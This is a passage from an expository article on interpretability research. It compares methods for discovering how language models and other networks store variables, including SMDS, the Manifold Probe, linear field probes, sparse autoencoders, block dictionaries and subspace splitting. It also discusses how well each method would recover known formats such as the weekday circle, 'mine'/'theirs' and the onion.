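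Chess is a less direct test. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024) reports that linear probes on chess-playing language models also worked for "mine" and "yours" but not for white and black. But chess is only partly symmetric because white and black pawns move in opposite directions, so swapping the colours preserves the legal moves only if we also turn the board around. The study also describes readings at the full stops in the game record, just before White's moves, where "mine" and "white" mean the same thing. A better test would be a version of Othello in which the two players have different rules for flipping discs. One set of neurons could then no longer serve both players, so "mine" and "theirs" should have less of an advantage.

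### Thirty directions or 270

Csordás and colleagues argue that the onion arises from limited capacity. A separate direction for every token at every position would require 270 directions (they say 300), far more than the 48 or 64 channels of the smallest networks, while an onion needs only 30. Consistent with this, the networks with 512 and 1,024 channels gave each position its own subspace.

The 270 directions can fit in far fewer than 270 channels. A linear readout can distinguish 30 points on a circle, so two channels per position would be enough in principle, or 18 for all nine positions in the list. That would leave little room for error, but a network with 64 channels has about seven per position.

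An onion isn't necessary with 64 channels. Networks of that size trained without feedback stored pairs of tokens in subspaces and repeated practically every list correctly, slightly more than the networks with feedback. The comparison at 48 channels fits the argument better, because the networks without feedback had trouble with the task while those with feedback still did well. Csordás and colleagues attribute that trouble to the number of directions.

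The onion therefore seems to depend on both feedback and a small state. Feedback makes it possible by identifying the token to remove next, and a small state favors it. These conditions don't explain why the 64-channel networks with feedback didn't store pairs, since feedback makes pairs easier to use too. Closing all the gates gradually may be easier to learn than closing groups of them one after another, but the study didn't test this.

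This explanation, too, came after the discovery. Csordás and colleagues thought of the onion only when they saw the gates close. From the capacity argument, they could have predicted that small networks would use a more compact format, but not that it would use magnitude. If the size of the state matters only relative to what it has to store, a network with 512 channels should also switch to an onion when the lists become long enough. The experiments did not test this, because they varied the number of channels but kept the maximum length at nine.

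## Can a format be found without guessing it first?

In most of these cases, a person noticed an odd pattern and then guessed what could produce it. The patterns included a neuron that fired on alternate moves, errors in a single digit, and gates that closed slowly. The calendar circles came closest to an exception because a program grouped the dictionary entries, but people still had to look through hundreds of plots.

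Guessing a format means guessing which variable the network stores and what shape its values form. The circular probe needed both guesses. Some newer methods need only the variable, since they can choose the shape from a list or work it out from the data, and others need neither guess.

### Comparing a list of shapes

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) scores several candidate shapes against the same activations. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, a later version of *Shape Happens*. The researcher gives each activation $x_i$ a label $y_i$, such as a date, rescaled so that the year runs from 0 to 1. A shape is then a rule for how far apart two labels should be. For a line, the distance is $\delta = |y_i - y_j|$. For a circle, it is

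$$d(y_i,y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big),$$

the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. On the line, 1 January and 31 December are as far apart as possible, while on the circle they almost touch. The method looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\Big)^2,$$

and then measures, on examples it hasn't trained on, how far the projected distances are from the ones the shape requires.

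Tiblias and colleagues tested how well seven shapes, including lines, circles, logarithmic lines and separate clusters, fitted a model's activations. Their prompts gave dates for three people and ended with words such as "The first person that took a bus was". Dates fitted a circle best, and durations fitted a logarithmic line. When the prompt asked who was born in spring, the activations at the end of the prompt fitted clusters best. The format can therefore depend on the question and on the position in the prompt.

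The scores for different shapes were often close together, so Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to settle the rankings. They suggest that a model may hold several arrangements at once. As with the circular probe, a good score for a variable with few values shows only that the shape is compatible with the activations. The method can't identify a shape that isn't on the list, and Tiblias and colleagues say that it tests hypotheses and doesn't discover new ones.

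### Letting the data choose the shape

The Manifold Probe, which Modell (2026) introduced in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, needs labels but no list of shapes. An ordinary regression has a fixed target, such as the year $z$, and looks for a direction that predicts it. The Manifold Probe looks for the direction $w$ and the target $f(z)$ together:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\ \sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lambda_f\int f''(z)^2\,dz.$$

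The function $f$ must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise $f = 0$ would fit perfectly but be useless. The last term penalises functions that bend sharply. The probe first finds the function of the year that is easiest to read, then the next easiest, and so on, with each function uncorrelated with those before it.

A second regression finds the direction $u_k$ along which the activations change with each function $f_k$. Together they give the curve

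$$\phi(z) = u_1f_1(z) + \dots + u_df_d(z).$$

The method therefore distinguishes the direction used to read a feature, $w$, from the direction used to store it, $u$. If a variable lay on a circle, its two most readable functions would be a cosine and a sine, and the formula would produce the circle without anyone having proposed it.

Modell tried the probe on Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The most readable function was almost exactly the release year, which is what an ordinary regression would be fitted to predict. The others rose and fell over the decades. After a rotation that makes the functions easier to interpret, five of them roughly picked out decades, although linear readouts explained only 34 to 44 per cent of their variation. For 17,381 places in the United States, the most readable function was more readable than latitude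 or longitude, and many of the rotated functions picked out single states.

To test whether the model used the curve, Modell added $100\,\phi(z)$ to the activation at the end of a title and asked the model for the release date, repeating this for each layer and target year. The answers shifted towards the target year when the edit was in an early or middle layer, but the effect was gone by layer 20. The curve is already in the activations' units, so a factor of 100 moves the activations far beyond their normal range. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that these directions affect the answer than that the model uses the curve's exact shape.

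The method may need tens of thousands of examples for a large model. It also assumes that the variable is independent of everything else in the activation, but release years are not. Disco songs cluster in the 1970s, for example, so a function that seems to detect that decade may partly be detecting the genre.

### One probe for each of many values

A researcher can also divide a continuous variable into steps, train a linear probe for each step and compare the probes. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one came close to the true distribution. The text never stated the mean, so the model must have had some estimate of it.

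The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The classifier is equivalent to nine linear probes, with a weight vector $\Psi(\mu)$ for each mean $\mu$, and they call such a family a linear field probe. Its accuracy rose from 87 per cent at the first layer to 99 per cent at the last. Neighbouring means had similar weight vectors, and the vector for a mean such as 350 could be estimated from those for 300 and 400. There is no reason to expect probes for unordered categories, such as cats, dogs, horses and raccoons, to form such a sequence.

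A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less well on pairs further along the scale, which the researchers took as a sign of curvature. This is convincing only if the probe gets a new threshold for each pair, because even on a straight line, the old threshold would put 650 and 700 on the same side.

Comparing the weight vectors can reveal an order or a ring that nobody had suggested. But the vectors describe how to read the variable, and Sarfati and colleagues stress that this can differ from how the activations are arranged. They also steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700 by editing the last layer. Halfway along a straight line, the predictions centred on 500 but were much too spread out. Following a curve through the averages kept the spread closer to its original value. These edits were next to the output and, as with the weekdays, smooth results there are weak evidence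 about earlier layers.

### How a dictionary covers a curve

All these methods need someone to name the variable first. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't, but they describe everything as a sum of single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can cover a curved shape:

- **Capture:** a small fixed group of entries, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, can rebuild every point on it.
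- **Shattering:** each entry covers its own stretch of the shape, like an entry for a single weekday.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping entries are active at each point, and no small group covers the whole.

The usual training penalty, on the sum of the coefficients, discourages a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from capturing a plane with just two dictionary entries. Suppose the plane has one entry along each axis, and an activation lies at (1, 1). Rebuilding it takes two coefficients that add up to 2. With an extra entry along the diagonal, a single coefficient of 1.41 rebuilds the same activation, so the penalty falls by 29 per cent. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that any such extra direction lowers the average training loss if activations are spread evenly around a circle and the penalty isn't too strong. Their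 proof doesn't cover SAEs that fix the number of active entries. If such an SAE allows only one active entry at a time, halving its error on a circle takes about twice as many entries.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on variables such as colour, temperature, age, weekday and year. For each variable, they added SAE entries one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the reconstruction of the activations. The fit kept improving well after the number of entries exceeded the number of dimensions that the variable's shape occupied, a pattern they call dilution. For the year variable, most of the SAEs had some entries that became active at ten-year intervals and others that responded to the decade. The entries differed considerably between SAE designs, but together the entries for a variable gave much the same arrangement of its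 values.

### Putting the pieces back together

To recover a shape from its pieces, one has to know which entries belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped entries whose vectors pointed in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail, because entries that together span a plane may be at right angles. They look instead at which entries are active at the same time, using the Ising model from physics. If $s_i$ is 1 when entry $i$ is active and −1 when it isn't, the model gives each combination the probability

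$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often an entry is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two entries tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other entries. For example, entries that jointly capture a shape are active together, while entries for Monday and Tuesday mostly exclude each other.

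In a test on three known variables with three entries each, the couplings separated the groups clearly, but the similarity of directions did not. The test covered only nine entries, though, and Engels and colleagues did find the calendar circles by similarity. The full search on Llama recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call this kind of grouping unreliable, because many entries respond to several things at once. They regard it as a workaround until better dictionaries exist.

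### Dictionaries of subspaces

One such design uses small blocks of directions instead of single ones. Dalili and Mahdavi trained a dictionary for GPT-2 with 4,096 blocks of six directions each, of which 20 may be active at a time. The penalty no longer depends on how many directions a block uses for a given activation, so cutting a circle into pieces has less advantage. A second penalty shrinks each block's unneeded dimensions.

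In a similar dictionary for Mistral 7B, a single block held the whole ring of months in calendar order. The researchers trained the dictionary without labels, then used month names to find the block. On text where a month name was likely to come next, removing the block's subspace from the activation lowered the probability of a month name from 86 to 41 per cent, while removing a random subspace had no effect. This shows that the block helps the model name a month, but not how the model tells the months apart.

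A block doesn't always correspond to a single variable. One GPT-2 block responded to days, months, years and seasons, in separate regions. The dictionary also reconstructed GPT-2's activations slightly less accurately than ordinary SAEs did.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) developed the same idea for image models in *Structuring Sparsity*. They first tested it on artificial activations made by adding points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Three versions of their method recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary SAE. They then applied it to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with neurons that each detect curves at particular angles. Researchers had studied these neurons for years as separate detectors, but a single block covered all the angles. The block contained waves that repeat every 360,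 180 and 120 degrees, much like the waves with several periods in number representations.

Block dictionaries still rely on the assumption that each variable occupies its own small linear subspace. A person also has to do the last step, which is to plot what is inside a block and recognise it.

### Splitting the whole space

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the entire activation space into orthogonal subspaces. It assumes that an activation is a sum of independent variables, each of which has one value at a time. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "a".

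Suppose a model stores the season as an angle in a plane and the language of a story, English or French, as 1 or −1 along a third axis. If we split the space correctly, the activations fall on four points in the plane and two on the axis. If we instead pair the first coordinate of the season with the language, they fall on six points in that plane and three on the remaining axis. Each activation has closer neighbours in the correct split because the activations fall on fewer points. Neighbour distance minimisation therefore rotates the space until the average distance to the nearest neighbour within each subspace is as small as possible. It starts with small subspaces and merges any two that still share too much information.

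Huang and Hahn tested the method on five pieces of information that earlier work had traced in GPT-2, such as the identity of the previous token. They swapped one subspace at a time between two runs and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. A score of 0 means the effect is spread evenly, and a score near 1 means one subspace has nearly all of it. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for groups of SAE entries and 0.21 for a random split. Within one layer, different subspaces held the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. Every subspace in these experiments had at least 32 dimensions, so a variable that needs only two would share its subspace with others.

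### Trying the methods on the known cases

The rest of this section is about which of these methods would have found the formats described earlier. Except for the results mentioned, its conclusions come from reasoning about how the methods work, not from experiments.

The weekday circle is the easiest case. SMDS includes circles in its list of shapes, the Manifold Probe would produce a cosine and a sine, and a field probe would show Sunday next to Monday. Among methods that use no labels, grouping SAE entries found the circle, and a block dictionary found the similar ring of months. None of these methods would have shown whether anything lies between the days. The Manifold Probe would have drawn a smooth curve through the gaps in any case, because it fits smooth functions.

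SMDS would have failed on the digit circles unless someone had first guessed that the pattern repeats every ten numbers and added a shape to match. The Manifold Probe would need only the numbers as labels. However, its penalty on bending is 10,000 times as large for a wave with period 10 as for an equally high wave with period 100, so it would find the short waves only if the data were clear enough for it to relax the penalty. With a field probe for every number up to 99, the similarities between weight vectors should show stripes ten numbers apart. The SAE entries that became active every ten years are a similar clue, and finding them required no labels.

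"Mine" and "theirs" are harder to find because the original labels were wrong. Given black, white and empty, the Manifold Probe would have found one readable function, which separates empty squares from occupied ones, and almost nothing for colour. That would have suggested a problem with the colour labels without showing what should replace them. An SAE could have produced an entry for "D2 is theirs" without labels, but someone would then have had to work out what the positions that activate it have in common, as Nanda did with a single neuron. A program could get further by multiplying the given labels by each quantity in a list and testing every product. It would find this code only if the list included whose turn it is.

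In their present form, none of these methods would recover the onion format. A block dictionary or a split of the space would find the subspace that the tokens share, but not the layers within it. Huang and Hahn interpret a subspace by collecting activations with a cosine similarity above 0.85 in most cases, and they cite the onion study as a case where this could go wrong. In the small example with two channels, the lists "a b c" and "a d c" have the states (0.99, 0.1) and (0.99, −0.1), which have a similarity of 0.98. The collected lists would all begin with "a", so a researcher would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the network remembers only the first token.

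The methods that use labels would give the same impression, since the first token would be easy to read and the later ones much harder. But a researcher could extend them by subtracting the average state for lists with the same first token and then repeating the fit. That would uncover the list one token at a time, without the researcher having to guess the onion format first.
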